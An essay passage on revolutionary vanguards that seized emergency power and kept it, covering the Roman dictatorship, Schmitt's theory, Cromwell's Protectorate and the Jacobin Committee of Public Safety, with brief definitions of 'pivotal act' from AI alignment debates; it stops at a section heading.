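# Revolutionary vanguards that seized power to avert catastrophe and then kept it

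## What it means to take power temporarily to avert catastrophe

In October 1917, just after his Bolshevik party overthrew the Russian government, Vladimir Lenin drafted a decree for the Second All-Russia Congress of Soviets of Workers' and Soldiers' Deputies. The decree set up a provisional government under his leadership, to rule "until the Constituent Assembly is convened". The assembly met only once, the following January, and his party stayed in power for more than seventy years.

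Other groups with high ideals have done something similar, including Oliver Cromwell's officers in England in the 1650s, the Jacobins in revolutionary France, and many generals who said they were only caretakers. They saw a catastrophe coming or already under way, and believed that nobody else both understood the danger and would act on it. So they took powers that the ordinary rules denied them and promised to return them once the danger had passed. Most kept them until they died or were forced out. Some were no doubt lying from the start, but the cases where the promise seems to have been sincere are more instructive, because a sincere promise is usually all the public can rely on.

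A *vanguard* is a small organised group that claims to act for a people or a class on the grounds that it understands their interests better than they do. A palace clique that wants the treasury is also small and organised, but it isn't a vanguard because it makes no such claim.

*Exceptional power* is authority beyond the ordinary rules, which its holders justify by citing a danger they say those rules cannot meet. Examples include rule by decree and arrest without trial. The *end condition* is the date or event at which that power is due to lapse. Anyone can tell when a date has passed, but someone has to declare that an event such as the end of the danger has happened. If the people who hold the power also make that declaration, the condition limits them only as much as they choose.

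A *provisional government* says it will rule only until the country has chosen a lawful successor, often through a *constituent assembly*, an elected body that meets to write a constitution. *Entrenchment* is the change by which power that a group took as temporary becomes power that nobody can make it give up. Rulers can therefore become entrenched early, while they still fully intend to leave. A ruler who resigns after years of unchecked rule was still entrenched, because nobody could have forced the resignation.

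### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman dictatorship is the classic attempt to limit exceptional power, but the word misleads modern readers. *Dictatorship in Rome* (2013) points out that "dictatorship" has had two distinct senses in Europe since at least Cromwell's time. The older sense is an exceptional but regular power that a magistrate received by a precisely defined procedure.

The Roman Republic divided executive work among many elected magistrates, with two consuls at the top and no single chief. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022, in *Collections*) treats the dictatorship as a set of customs, since Rome had no written constitution. By his account, when a crisis seemed to need a single chief, the Senate recommended a dictator. The Senate could only advise, so a consul made the appointment. If the two consuls disagreed about the choice, they drew lots for the right to make it. The consul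 could name anyone except himself. In 249 BC, a consul who was furious with the Senate named his own former slave, and the appointment was valid, though the Romans soon made the man abdicate.

A Roman dictator received a stated task, most often a war. Sometimes it was to hold elections while both consuls were away, and once it was to enrol new senators after many had died at the battle of Cannae in 216 BC. His power was close to complete within the task but much more limited outside it. The other magistrates stayed in office, and he could not control the tribunes of the plebs, officials charged with protecting the people's interests. He could propose a law to an assembly but could not make one himself. His soldiers were a citizen militia, so to abolish the voting assemblies he would have had to win over the voters in his own ranks. He left office when the task was done or after six months,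 whichever came first.

Devereaux counts roughly 70 dictators and 85 terms between 501 and 202 BC, and none of these men seized the state. Cincinnatus became a legend for resigning after fifteen days in 458 BC, but only his speed was unusual. Because the term was so short, a dictator gained little by serving all of it and could greatly improve his reputation by resigning early. Manius Valerius, dictator in 494 BC, defeated the external enemy, urged the Senate to compromise with the discontented plebs, and resigned when the senators refused.

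The six-month limit on Roman dictators was less firm than it looks. According to a review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, Mark Wilson's *Dictator* (2022), a book-length history of the office, finds that ancient writers mention the limit for the first dictators, that some later ones served longer, and that the working rule was to resign once the task was complete. *Dictator* also puts the number of times the office was used at 85 or more. In the 66 cases that the review counts, one dictator tried to stay beyond his mandate.

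If Wilson is right, Rome's end condition was in practice an event rather than a date, which is the kind that rulers can stretch. It held anyway. Part of the reason must be that the tasks were narrow enough for everyone to see when they were finished. Wilson himself stresses how isolated the dictator stood before the whole community, without an army loyal to him in person. (Some caution is in order about the early cases. Romans began to write their history only after the dictatorship as a military command had passed out of living memory, and tales of public-spirited dictators may have improved in the telling.)

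In the 1510s, Niccolò Machiavelli defended the Roman dictatorship against a writer who blamed it for Caesar's tyranny. In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of the *Discourses on Livy*, he answers that the title of dictator was incidental, because "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". He blames Rome's ruin on the authority that citizens took for themselves through long commands. He argues that a dictator cannot do lasting harm if he serves briefly, for one cause, among citizens who are not yet corrupt, and may not touch the authority of the Senate or the people.

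Machiavelli also thought that republics need an office with lawful emergency powers, because their councils move slowly. A republic without one must either keep its rules and perish or break them to survive. Breaking them does harm later, because once people are used to breaking the rules for good ends, somebody will break them for bad ends under the same pretext. This argument applies to every vanguard, including those with good intentions.

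Sulla and Caesar kept the title of dictator but discarded most of the old rules of the office. The Romans appointed no dictator between 202 BC and 82 BC, when the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla took Rome by force. One consul was dead and the other had fled, so Sulla had the Senate pick a stand-in official whose only lawful job was to hold elections, and made this official propose a law instead. The assembly passed it while Sulla's army was killing his opponents by the thousand. The law created a dictator "for reforming the constitution of the Republic", a task no earlier dictator had been given. Sulla could legislate alone, the tribunes could not stop him, and his term had no limit.

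Sulla did resign within about three years, and Devereaux thinks that, despite his cruelty, he sincerely believed in the Republic he was repairing. But he had set a precedent. Julius Caesar became dictator under a similar law in 49 BC, renewed the office repeatedly, and made it perpetual in early 44 BC, weeks before his assassination. In *Dictator*, Wilson reads the Latin *perpetuus* as "uninterrupted", meaning that Caesar intended to keep his powers for as long as he saw fit, which is essentially what entrenchment means.

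Neither Sulla nor Caesar needed the dictatorship to take Rome. Each had already marched on the city with soldiers who had served under him for years, Sulla's for more than five years by his second march and Caesar's in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC. Devereaux therefore concludes, much as Machiavelli did, that the damage came from long commands and the decay of the institutions around the dictatorship.

### Restoring an order and founding one

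Sulla's task of reforming the constitution was different in kind from winning a war, and the German jurist Carl Schmitt built a theory on that difference. Schmitt had helped to administer martial law in Munich during the First World War, and he sided with the Nazis after 1933. His record is a good reason to treat the theory with care, but its central distinction is still useful.

In *Dictatorship*, first published in German in 1921, Schmitt (2014) distinguishes two types of dictatorship. The clearest definitions come from a 1926 article quoted by the English translators. In a *commissarial dictatorship*, the dictator holds a mandate from the constitution and, despite having extra-legal authority, stays within the order that issued it. A *sovereign dictatorship* treats the whole existing legal order as obsolete and aims to create a completely new one. The early Roman dictators belong to the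 first type. The second, on Schmitt's account, arrived with the French Revolution, whose governments claimed to decide in the name of the French people while ruling them by dictatorial methods.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains that a sovereign dictator cannot point to any formal authorisation. The old constitution is gone, the new one is not yet in force, and until it is, the people have no procedure for forming a common will. Schmitt answered that a people exists, and has the right to give itself a constitution, before any constitution does. Even if Schmitt was right, the people still have no way to tell the dictator that he has misunderstood them.

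The promise to return power runs into the same gap. A Roman dictator could give up power because the consuls, the Senate and the assemblies were still there to govern without him. A group that means to found a new order has abolished the institutions that could have taken power back, or at least declared them illegitimate. The remaining end condition is the completion of the new order, and the group itself decides when that has happened. It must also create any body that could tell it to leave, or at least allow that body to meet.

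Some founders do give up power. Schmitt's own example of a sovereign dictator is a national assembly after a revolution, and Germany had recently had one. The German National Assembly began work in February 1919, its constitution took effect that August, and voters elected an ordinary parliament in June 1920. But voters had also elected the National Assembly, and unlike a vanguard that governs alone, it included rival parties that had to share power in a coalition.

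Schmitt and Machiavelli also disagree about whether law can govern an emergency. Machiavelli wanted a republic to have a lawful remedy ready for every emergency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schmitt held that nobody can foresee future emergencies or the means they will require, so the law can at best settle who decides. Roman practice suggests that settling who decides achieves a great deal, provided that those who declare the emergency are not those who receive the power. In Rome, the Senate and the consuls declared the emergency and someone else took command, whereas a vanguard declares the emergency and takes the power itself.

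### Why temporary power lasts

Explanations of why vanguards keep power fall into roughly five kinds, based on circumstances, beliefs, organisation, incentives and the selection of leaders. The first is that the danger was real and continued, and that civil war or invasion would have driven any government to keep its powers. The second is that people who are certain where God or history is heading find it hard to see a vote against them as anything but an error to correct. The third is that any disciplined organisation tends to concentrate decisions in a few hands, including decisions about who may replace those few. The fourth is that rulers who have jailed and killed their opponents have reason to fear what will happen to them out of office. The fifth is that struggles inside the group reward ruthlessness, so those who would have kept the promise to give up power are no longer in charge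 when it falls due.

All five explanations can be true of the same regime, but they differ on what might have helped. If circumstances were to blame, the rulers should have relaxed their control once peace came. If fear of reprisal was to blame, a credible amnesty might have done more than peace. If selection was to blame, even admirable founders offer little reassurance, because others may be in power when it is time to leave.

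Cromwell, the Jacobins and the Bolsheviks are famous largely because of how things turned out, so they are not a random sample of the groups that took exceptional power and promised to return it. A committee that ruled by decree for one winter and then dissolved itself may appear only in a local history. Historians can study the famous cases to learn how entrenchment happened, and comparing them with leaders who stepped down can suggest what made the difference. But the famous cases are not enough to estimate how often entrenchment happens, because the estimate would also have to count the forgotten groups.

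Rome gives an idea of how large the error can be. Of Sulla and Caesar, one kept the dictatorship for good, a rate of one in two. Including the 85 earlier terms, and counting Sulla and Caesar once each, lowers the rate to about one in 87. Even 85 terms without a seizure of power don't show that the risk was close to zero. If each term had carried an independent 3.5 percent chance of a seizure, Rome would still have had about one chance in twenty of avoiding one in all 85. None of these figures applies to vanguards, since somebody else chose to give the early dictators their power.

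Two further terms come from debates about artificial intelligence. *Decisive AI* is AI strong enough that whoever controls it could overrule every other power. A *pivotal act* is a single action, usually imagined as using AI, that ends the danger of an AI catastrophe. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the original, wider definition, which covers any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. One of its examples is a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, "in the nice case, only temporarily". In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch contrasts the pivotal act with a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each bring about part of the change and no single institution imposes the whole.

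## Cromwell and the godly minority, 1653–1660

Oliver Cromwell believed that England should have parliaments, but between 1653 and 1658 he purged or broke up every elected parliament he had to work with. He thought he was serving the whole nation, while only a minority of it wanted what he wanted, and a free election would have handed power to his opponents. A vanguard in that position can give up its programme, or it can keep changing who may vote, who may sit and how long the assembly lasts. (The Bolsheviks faced the same choice in January 1918, after voters had given other parties most of the seats in the promised assembly.)

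Parliament went to war with King Charles I in 1642, and Cromwell, a minor country gentleman and member of the House of Commons, became one of its leading generals. After the army beat the king, many members still wanted to come to terms with him. In December 1648 soldiers kept those members out of the House, an event known as Pride's Purge. The remaining members, the Rump, put the king on trial, and after his execution in January 1649 they abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords. They declared that the people were "the original of all just power" and that the Commons represented the people. The historian Blair Worden observes in *Oliver Cromwell and Parliament* that the purge had made this hard to believe.

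Cromwell drew his support from the godly, the earnest Protestants whom their enemies called Puritans. According to David L. Smith's *Oliver Cromwell and the People of God*, he used the phrase "people of God" both for the whole English nation, which he thought God had chosen as He once chose Israel, and for the godly minority within it, whose members belonged to several rival churches. He insisted that the nation and the godly had the same interests, and in 1657 he called it "a pitiful fancy, and wild and ignorant" to think otherwise. He had reportedly made a vanguard's claim more bluntly in July 1647, when he told the army's council of war that the question was "what's for their good, not what pleases them".

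### From the Rump to the Nominated Assembly

By 1653 the officers were tired of the Rump. According to the Cromwell Association's *The Protectorate*, they had only ever seen it as a stopgap, and they complained that it had done too little to reform the law, relieve the poor and promote godly religion. They wanted it to settle a permanent constitution and then dissolve itself, and they objected that it was clinging to power instead of holding elections.

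That April the Rump was about to pass a bill for new elections when, on the 20th, Cromwell came to the House with soldiers, called the members drunkards and whoremasters, and cleared the chamber. Worden concludes that Cromwell expelled the Rump because it had decided to hold elections, although he had been complaining that it refused to. The bill barred royalists but would have let in the Presbyterians, whom the army had purged in 1648. They wanted a single national church and disliked both the army and the religious liberty it demanded. Smith (2019), in *Oliver Cromwell and Parliamentary Government, 1649–1658*, gives much the same explanation, that the plan contained nothing to keep out people whom Cromwell considered ungodly. The Cromwell Association reports only that the officers believed the bill was faulty in some way.

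Two days later Cromwell published a declaration saying that the Rump would never have achieved what "God, His people, and the whole nation expected". The wording implies that all three wanted the same thing. Of the three, only the nation could have said for itself what it wanted, and the bill would have given it the chance to do so.

The army was entrenched from that day, but Cromwell did not keep power for himself. Smith thinks he probably had more freedom of action in these weeks than at any later time, and that people who see him as power-hungry have always struggled to explain what he did next.

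Cromwell called a new assembly of about 140 men. London's radical congregations nominated members and the army's council added others, looking for people who feared God and had proved their loyalty. This Nominated Assembly, or Barebone's Parliament (after a member named Praise-God Barebone), met on 4 July 1653, and Cromwell gave it supreme authority. On paper, rule by nominated assembly had an end date. This one would sit for about eighteen months, a second would follow for a year, and elections would return in the mid-1650s. Worden thinks the return to elections plainly depended on whether the nation accepted the godly reformation that the army meant to impose in the meantime.

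The assembly did not last long. Its moderates fell out with a smaller, more active group who wanted to abolish the existing courts and church arrangements before anyone had agreed on replacements. On 12 December the moderates moved that sitting any longer "will not be for the Good of the Commonwealth". *House of Commons Journal Volume 7*, available on British History Online, records that the Speaker and many members then went to Whitehall to return to Cromwell the powers "which they received from him". Cromwell later denied knowing about this in advance. The Cromwell Association thinks it likely that the leading moderates were working with the men who set up the next government, because Major-General John Lambert had apparently been drafting a constitution since the autumn.

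The members had been chosen for their godliness, but they still disagreed about what a godly country should do first. Unlike Rome, England had no other institution ready to take over when they resigned, because the army and its allies had already removed the king, the Lords and the elected Commons. The resignation therefore returned power to the army's commander.

### A constitution that Parliament could not amend

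Lambert read his draft constitution to a meeting of officers on 13 December. When some of them tried to discuss it, he told them the decision had already been made, without saying by whom. Three days later Cromwell swore to govern by it as Lord Protector, an office he would hold for life.

This constitution, the Instrument of Government, limited Cromwell more than his title suggests. He needed the consent of Parliament, or of a Council when Parliament was not sitting, to make war or peace, deploy the army, fill the great offices of state and spend much of the revenue. He could not dismiss the councillors. He could block a bill only if he judged that it contradicted the constitution. A new Parliament of 460 members would meet every three years and sit for at least five months. When he died, the Council would elect his successor.

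Other clauses protected the new government from the voters. The Instrument excluded royalists, and the Council could turn away any elected member who was not "of known integrity, fearing God, and of good conversation". Parliament could not lawfully change the Instrument, which had no amendment procedure. Until the first Parliament met in September 1654, the Protector and Council could make laws by themselves, and they passed more than 180 ordinances.

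One change to the draft may matter more than any of these clauses. The evidence is thin, but Worden finds that the drafters first treated much of the executive power as a loan from Parliament to the Protector and Council between its sessions, which Parliament could take back when it met. Cromwell pressed them to remove that principle, and they did. Nothing else in the draft came as close to giving others a way to reclaim his power.

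The Parliament of 1654 regarded the Instrument as an army decree and immediately began writing its own constitution. Eight days into the session, Cromwell required members to sign a pledge, the Recognition, to keep their seats. It bound them to certain "fundamentals", including liberty of conscience in religion. Between fifty and eighty members withdrew in protest.

The members who stayed went on rewriting the constitution. They were willing to have Cromwell as Protector and copied clauses from the Instrument without acknowledgement, but they insisted that Parliament should decide what powers he had. In Worden's view, this gave Cromwell a real choice. He could at last have a lawful title if he held power by Parliament's permission and left religious liberty under its control. He refused. The Instrument guaranteed the members five months but did not specify what kind of month, so Cromwell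 counted in lunar months of 28 days and dissolved Parliament on 22 January 1655, about two weeks before five calendar months were up.

### The case for Cromwell

In the speech that dissolved this Parliament, Cromwell said he did not wish to remain Protector "an hour longer" than he could preserve England's just rights and protect liberty of conscience for the people of God. There are good reasons to think he meant it. He had given supreme power to the Nominated Assembly when nobody could have forced him to, and two years after the speech he refused a crown.

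Cromwell's fear for liberty of conscience was also well founded. Many members of Parliament thought that toleration would spread "damnable heresies". In December 1656 the Commons judged James Nayler, a Quaker accused of blasphemy, and had him flogged and branded. *The Cromwellian 'Other House' and the Search for a Settlement, 1656-1659* (Fitzgibbons, 2010) notes that they did so without first consulting Cromwell. Charles II and James II also had to bypass Parliament when they wanted to help religious dissenters. After 1660 the restored monarchy persecuted people whom Cromwell had protected.

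A free election in the 1650s might well have ended peaceful people's freedom to worship. Many people today would agree that such a freedom should not depend on a majority vote. Cromwell also complained, fairly, that every sect demanded liberty for itself and refused it to the others once it had power. His regime did some lasting good. Smith credits it with helping Protestant dissent take root so firmly that the governments after 1660 could not destroy it.

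This is a strong argument for stopping Parliament from punishing dissenters, but Cromwell also wanted to change how everyone else lived, and his own toleration excluded Catholics and anyone campaigning to bring back bishops. His promise to leave had a further weakness, because only he could judge when the godly were safe. He would always have a reason to stay while they remained a minority that a free Parliament might persecute.

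### The Major-Generals and the elections of 1656

Cromwell kept treating his ordinances as law after the dissolution, although Parliament had endorsed none of them. He also raised money without its consent, which had been a major grievance against Charles I. In March 1655 royalists rose in Wiltshire. That spring an expedition against the Spanish in the Caribbean failed, and Cromwell took both setbacks as rebukes from God.

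Cromwell responded by dividing England and Wales into regions and putting a Major-General in charge of each. The Major-Generals were to tighten security and enforce the laws against drunkenness, swearing, plays and Sabbath-breaking. A special tax on former royalists, the Decimation Tax, paid for the system. Smith cites the most detailed study, by Christopher Durston, who found that the Major-Generals made the regime somewhat more secure but "failed unequivocally" to create a more godly society. In much of England, few people wanted a more godly society.

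The cost of war with Spain forced Cromwell to call another Parliament in 1656. Cries of "No swordsmen! No decimators!" dominated the elections. Before the members could meet, Cromwell and the Council excluded just over a hundred of them, more than a fifth of the House.

Cromwell opened the session by defending the Major-Generals as a necessity. In his speech, recorded in *Guibon Goddard's Journal* (British History Online), he described plots to kill him in his bed, an army gathering around the exiled Charles Stuart at Bruges, and English radicals ready to ally with the royalists. "If this were to be done again, I would do it," he said. He argued that if a government never went beyond the law, "the throat of the nation" might be cut while it waited for a new law. Machiavelli had worried about the same delay, but he wanted the law to provide an emergency office in advance, whereas Cromwell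 claimed the right to decide for himself when necessity overrode the law.

Even without the excluded members, the House voted in January 1657 against the bill that would have kept the system going, and the rule of the Major-Generals ended.

### The crown and the Other House

The lawyers and other civilians in this Parliament wanted to know exactly what powers the Protector had, and in February 1657 they offered to make him king. Kingship would have given the regime a legal form that English law already recognised and provided for the succession. Almost all the army's leaders opposed the offer, saying that their comrades had not died for this.

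Cromwell took more than two months to decide before refusing to restore the title of king, which Providence had "destroyed, and laid in the dust". Smith doubts that he feared a mutiny and thinks he took the army's opposition as a sign that God was also opposed. Worden leaves open whether Cromwell acted from conscience, yielded to pressure from the army and the congregations, or calculated that a later Parliament might be a better time to accept.

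Cromwell did accept most of the rest of the new constitution, the Humble Petition and Advice. It transferred the power to exclude lawfully elected members from him to the House itself. It also created a second chamber, the Other House, with up to seventy life members whom the Protector would choose and the Commons approve. Fitzgibbons argues that this offered Cromwell a permanent way to protect a minority interest without purges. He would no longer need to keep hostile members out of the Commons if his own nominees could block their bills.

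The Humble Petition also promised wide religious freedom, and Cromwell called the promise "the greatest provision that ever was made" for liberty of conscience. He had won more for that liberty by bargaining with a Parliament, though a purged one, than by dissolving one.

The settlement broke down as soon as Parliament reassembled in January 1658. The members Cromwell had excluded in 1656 took their seats, while many of his most influential supporters had left the Commons for the Other House, where only 42 of his 62 nominees had agreed to serve. His opponents refused to recognise the new chamber, and their campaign spread beyond Parliament until he feared for the loyalty of the army. After two weeks he dissolved Parliament with the words "let God be judge between you and me", to which many members reportedly answered "Amen".

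### Aims, parliaments or soldiers

Historians disagree about why the Protectorate's parliaments failed, and how far they did. Smith (2017), in *Oliver Cromwell and the Protectorate Parliaments*, attributes the failure mainly to Cromwell's vision of a godly commonwealth, which most members did not share, so no Parliament could have satisfied him. Worden gives more weight to the regime's military origin. The Presbyterians of 1654 could have lived with most of the Instrument, but they could not accept that soldiers had imposed it. Smith reports that Peter Gaunt and Ivan Roots both warn against overlooking the laws these parliaments passed. If they are right, the parliaments were less of a failure than Cromwell's disappointment suggests.

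Smith's explanation best fits 1653, when Cromwell's aims were the reason he could not risk an election. But each use of force then gave people a new reason to oppose him, including some who might have put up with his religious policy, so the purges added to the majority he needed to keep out. He had seen the danger soon after the civil war, when he told his fellow soldiers, "That which you have by force, I look upon as nothing." By 1656 the voters were shouting about swordsmen and taxes.

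### The fall of Richard Cromwell

Cromwell died in September 1658, and the short rule of his son Richard comes close to testing Worden's explanation. Richard leaned towards the regime's civilian supporters, and nobody purged his Parliament when it met in 1659. Many of the new members were inexperienced conservatives, and a few were secret royalists. Yet Fitzgibbons recounts that, after long debates, the Commons voted to recognise the Other House and work with it. This suggests that an unpurged House could cooperate with a Protector, at least one who was not trying to impose a reformation on it.

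In April 1659 Richard Cromwell and the Commons moved to stop the officers' General Council from meeting and to send the officers back to their regiments. Officers in the Other House tried to block the measure, but Oliver had given civilians a slight majority there. The officers then used their troops to force Richard to dissolve Parliament, and by May the Protectorate had ended.

Massarella (1977) recounts in *The Politics of the Army 1647-1660* how the Rump returned to power in May 1659, six years after Cromwell had expelled it. A faction of the army threw it out again in October, but the Rump returned when that faction collapsed. Early in 1660 petitioners called for a "free parliament", meaning one that voters had freely chosen and that no soldiers would purge. Royalists and Presbyterians hoped for different things from it, but they agreed that nothing else could settle their differences.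 The monarchy returned that spring, less than two years after Cromwell's death.

The regime had depended on the army and on Cromwell's ability to manage it. He was a general whom most of the officers would follow and a country gentleman with whom civilian politicians could bargain, and when the two sides clashed he put the army first. Richard could satisfy only the civilians. Finding a successor is hard for any regime built around one leader, and it was harder here because the officers could remove a Protector but could not create a government that the rest of the country would accept as lawful. They were also running out of money, since the Protectorate had gone heavily into debt paying for a large army and navy.

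When Cromwell died, the officers could not claim the support of voters, as an elected party could have, because they had spent years overriding them. Cromwell had expelled the Rump to prevent an election that would have let the Presbyterians back in. When the election finally came, in 1660, it brought in both Presbyterians and royalists.

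## The Jacobin emergency government, 1793–1795

On 10 October 1793 the National Convention, the elected assembly that governed revolutionary France, decreed that the government would be "revolutionary until the peace". The Convention and its committees controlled when that limit would be reached, because they ran the war and would decide when to make peace. They could also hold that peace had not arrived as long as they believed there were enemies inside the country. By October the Convention had already completed its original task of writing a constitution, and voters had approved it.

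The Convention first met in September 1792, after a rising in Paris overthrew the monarchy, and it executed Louis XVI the following January. By spring France was at war with most of Europe, and peasants in the Vendée, in western France, had rebelled against conscription. The Jacobins were a political club whose deputies dominated the Mountain, the Convention's radical wing. Their main rivals, the Girondins, were also republicans but distrusted the Paris crowds. "Jacobin government" is a loose label for the government that followed. Carvalho (2025), in *A historiografia do (T)terror na Revolução Francesa*, notes that three members of its main committee did not belong to the club, and that only about 800 of some 6,000 popular societies in France were affiliated with the club.

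### A committee for one month

The Convention set up the Committee of Public Safety on 6 April 1793. According to the decree, translated in Alpha History's *The Committee of Public Safety is formed (1793)*, nine deputies would meet in secret, supervise the ministers and take urgent defence measures. They could arrest only the government's own agents, and they had to report to the Convention in writing every week. The last article established the Committee "only for one month".

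This was a sensible limit, because the Committee would lapse unless the Convention voted every month to continue it. The vote had some force at first, and in July the Convention re-elected the Committee without Georges Danton, who had dominated it. Archontology's *France* records that the Convention then kept extending the term. The same twelve men served from late September 1793 until July 1794, except for one who was arrested on the others' orders and guillotined.

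The monthly vote lost its force partly because the Convention had been purged. On 2 June 1793 an armed crowd and the Paris National Guard surrounded the hall and made the deputies order the arrest of the leading Girondins. As after Pride's Purge in England, the remaining members could still vote, but they had seen what might happen to opponents. The Girondins had helped to create both the Committee and the Revolutionary Tribunal, a special court for political crimes. As Carvalho points out, both date from the months when Girondins led the Convention. In October the Tribunal condemned the Girondin leaders to death.

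Meanwhile the Convention had finished a very democratic constitution, which local assemblies of voters approved by a huge margin over the summer. The Convention nationale's *Procès-verbal des monumens, de la Marche et des Discours de la Fête*, the official record of the inauguration festival on 10 August, describes the whole country adopting it "by the same acclamations". To complete its task and give up power, as a Roman dictator did, the Convention would have had to hold elections during an invasion and several revolts. It chose to delay them.

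The decree of 10 October, which Louis de Saint-Just proposed for the Committee, made the delay official. The text, given in Alpha History's *The National Convention creates emergency government (1793)*, put ministers, generals and public bodies under the Committee's surveillance. The Committee would also recommend generals for the Convention to appoint, but it still had to report every week.

The October decree also made continuation the default. Under the April decree, the Committee's power lapsed unless the Convention voted to extend it, whereas the October decree kept the emergency government in place until the peace and had no article on who would decide that peace had come. The Convention still renewed the Committee's powers each month, but the constitution stayed suspended regardless of those votes.

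On 4 December, or 14 Frimaire in the Republic's new calendar, a further law made local authorities answer to the central government. The law was partly a response to deputies on mission, generals and local committees, who had all been using terror as they saw fit. Carvalho reports the historian Jean-Clément Martin's view that the December arrangements returned control to the Convention. But the law also left the provinces with few lawful means of resisting decisions made in Paris.

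### Robespierre's argument for waiting

Maximilien Robespierre, a lawyer from Arras, had joined the Committee in July and become its best-known speaker. On 25 December, in his *Rapport sur les principes du gouvernement révolutionnaire*, he explained to the Convention why it should not yet put the constitution into force.

Robespierre argued that constitutional government exists to preserve a republic and revolutionary government exists to found one. (Schmitt later based his two types of dictatorship on much the same distinction.) In Robespierre's view, founding a republic meant fighting its enemies, so the government had to act quickly and with fewer fixed rules. In peacetime it was almost enough to protect individuals against the abuse of public power, but in a revolution public power had to defend itself against the factions attacking it. A constitution that came into force too early would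 shelter the people trying to destroy it. He compared the constitution to a ship that was built to sail but that it would be foolish to launch in a storm, and he said the people had ordered the Convention to wait for calm.

This position has considerable merit. When voters approved the constitution, foreign troops were on French soil in three corners of the country and Lyon was at war with the Convention. Robespierre also accepted limits on the revolutionary government. He said it should follow ordinary principles wherever it could do so without endangering public liberty, and avoid restrictions that served no purpose. He warned against treating honest patriots as criminals for going too far.

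The argument is weaker because it is unclear how anyone would recognise the calm. Outsiders can see whether two countries have signed a peace treaty, but Robespierre wanted the people delivered first from "all" their enemies, and he spent much of the speech on hidden ones. He spoke six days after republican troops had retaken the port of Toulon from the British and their royalist allies. He opened by warning that success puts weak souls to sleep, and he cited the victory itself as proof that foreign agents had infested the armies. He said these agents would direct the counter-revolution "eternally", and that if the government threatened them, they plotted in the dark "under the mask of patriotism". On those premises, neither a victory nor a quiet month could show that the danger had passed.

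He also said that the government should use force in proportion to the conspirators' boldness or treachery. That rule is reasonable if someone independent judges the treachery, but here the government itself would judge it.

Robespierre warned that liberty would be lost if revolutionary government ever fell into impure hands, and said the people's trust rested more on the Convention's character than on the institution. But if good character is the main safeguard, the obvious way to maintain it is to remove people whose character looks doubtful. In the speech he described the government steering between two reefs, weakness and recklessness. By the following April the Tribunal had condemned a faction on each side, first the followers of Jacques Hébert, who wanted harsher measures, and then Danton, Camille Desmoulins and their allies, who wanted more leniency. After that, anyone who argued that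 the emergency was easing was making the same argument as people convicted of treason.

### The danger and the executions

If danger drove the repression, executions should have been most common where and when the Republic was most threatened. The historian Donald Greer tested this statistically in *The Incidence of the Terror during the French Revolution* (1935), which Cralli's *Rivoluzione Francese e Terrore. Il dibattito Storiografico* (2011) summarises in detail. Greer counted 16,594 death sentences between March 1793 and August 1794, working largely from earlier lists based on court registers.

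The real toll was much higher. *Contabilità numerica delle vittime e recenti definizioni del Terrore*, a collection of extracts from historians, gives Greer's estimate that another 10,000 to 12,000 people were executed without trial. His total, including deaths in prison, was 35,000 to 40,000. That leaves out most of the people who died in the civil war in the Vendée. Recent demographic work puts the deaths there at about 170,000, not counting republican soldiers.

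Greer's regional counts strongly support the link with danger. The main regions of civil war were the west, whose thirteen departments had 8,674 death sentences, or 52 percent of the total, and the south-east, which includes Lyon and had 3,258, or about 20 percent. Paris had 2,639. The thirteen departments of the centre had only 124, and six departments in France had none. Nearly three quarters of the charges Greer could identify were for sedition, mostly armed revolt or resistance to conscription. One law, which ordered death within 24 hours for rebels captured with weapons, led to more executions than all the others combined. The Convention had passed it almost unanimously on 19 March 1793, before the Committee of Public Safety existed.

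The dates fit less well. The table sets Greer's monthly pattern, as Cralli reports it, beside the main events of the war.

| Period | War and revolt | Executions after a death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 1793 | The Vendée rises and General Dumouriez defects | 210 in April, of which 175 were in the west |
| May–August 1793 | Invasion on several fronts; Lyon and other cities revolt | Under 100 a month, with the lowest figure in August |
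| September–November 1793 | Republican troops retake Lyon on 9 October | A steady rise |
| December 1793–January 1794 | Republican troops retake Toulon and crush the main Vendéan army | About half of all executions, with the peak in January |
| February–March 1794 | Open revolt continues only in the Vendée | A sharp fall |
| April–May 1794 | The army prepares an offensive abroad | A rise in April, more than half of it in the west, then a slight fall |
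| June–July 1794 | Victory over the Austrian-led army at Fleurus on 26 June | A second rise, with Paris now at the centre |

Executions were low in the summer of 1793, and August had the fewest in the table, although the Republic was in greater danger that summer than at any later point the table covers. The encyclopaedia article *Reign of Terror* puts the share of executions before November 1793 at only about 4 percent. Greer's explanation is that the Convention hesitated to turn an emergency measure into a permanent policy and first tried to conciliate its opponents.

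The republicans were winning by the time executions peaked that winter. This alone is weak evidence against the danger theory, because an army must capture rebels before it can execute them. But it does mean many of the victims belonged to a side that had already lost.

The rise in executions in June and July 1794 is harder to explain by danger. On 10 June (22 Prairial) the Convention passed a law from the Committee that removed nearly all means of defence before the Tribunal and made death the only penalty. It defined enemies of the people as those who sought to destroy public liberty "either by force or by cunning", in Alpha History's translation. The Tribunal in Paris condemned 377 people in the five months to the end of March, or between two and three a day, by one count that Martin cites in *Contabilità numerica*. Between 14 June and 27 July the Paris guillotine killed 1,366 or 1,515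 people, depending on the count, or more than thirty a day. Fleurus removed the immediate threat of invasion, but the executions continued for another month.

Some of the rise in Paris occurred because the government closed most of the provincial revolutionary courts that spring and sent their cases to the capital, although the national total rose too. The law also followed a scare in late May, when a man tried to assassinate one member of the Committee and police arrested a young woman near Robespierre's lodgings on suspicion of planning to kill him. The Convention passed the law sixteen days before the victory at Fleurus, when deputies did not yet know that France would win in the north. These circumstances help explain why the Convention passed the law, but not why it left the law in force through July.

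The victims changed as well. Cralli reports that about three quarters of those who died before June 1794 came from the lower classes, while 57 percent of those who died in June and July came from the wealthier classes. Greer thought that most of the people condemned before about May were probably guilty as charged, but he did not think so of those condemned in the last weeks, when accusers were inventing plots among the prisoners.

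### Circumstances or ideology

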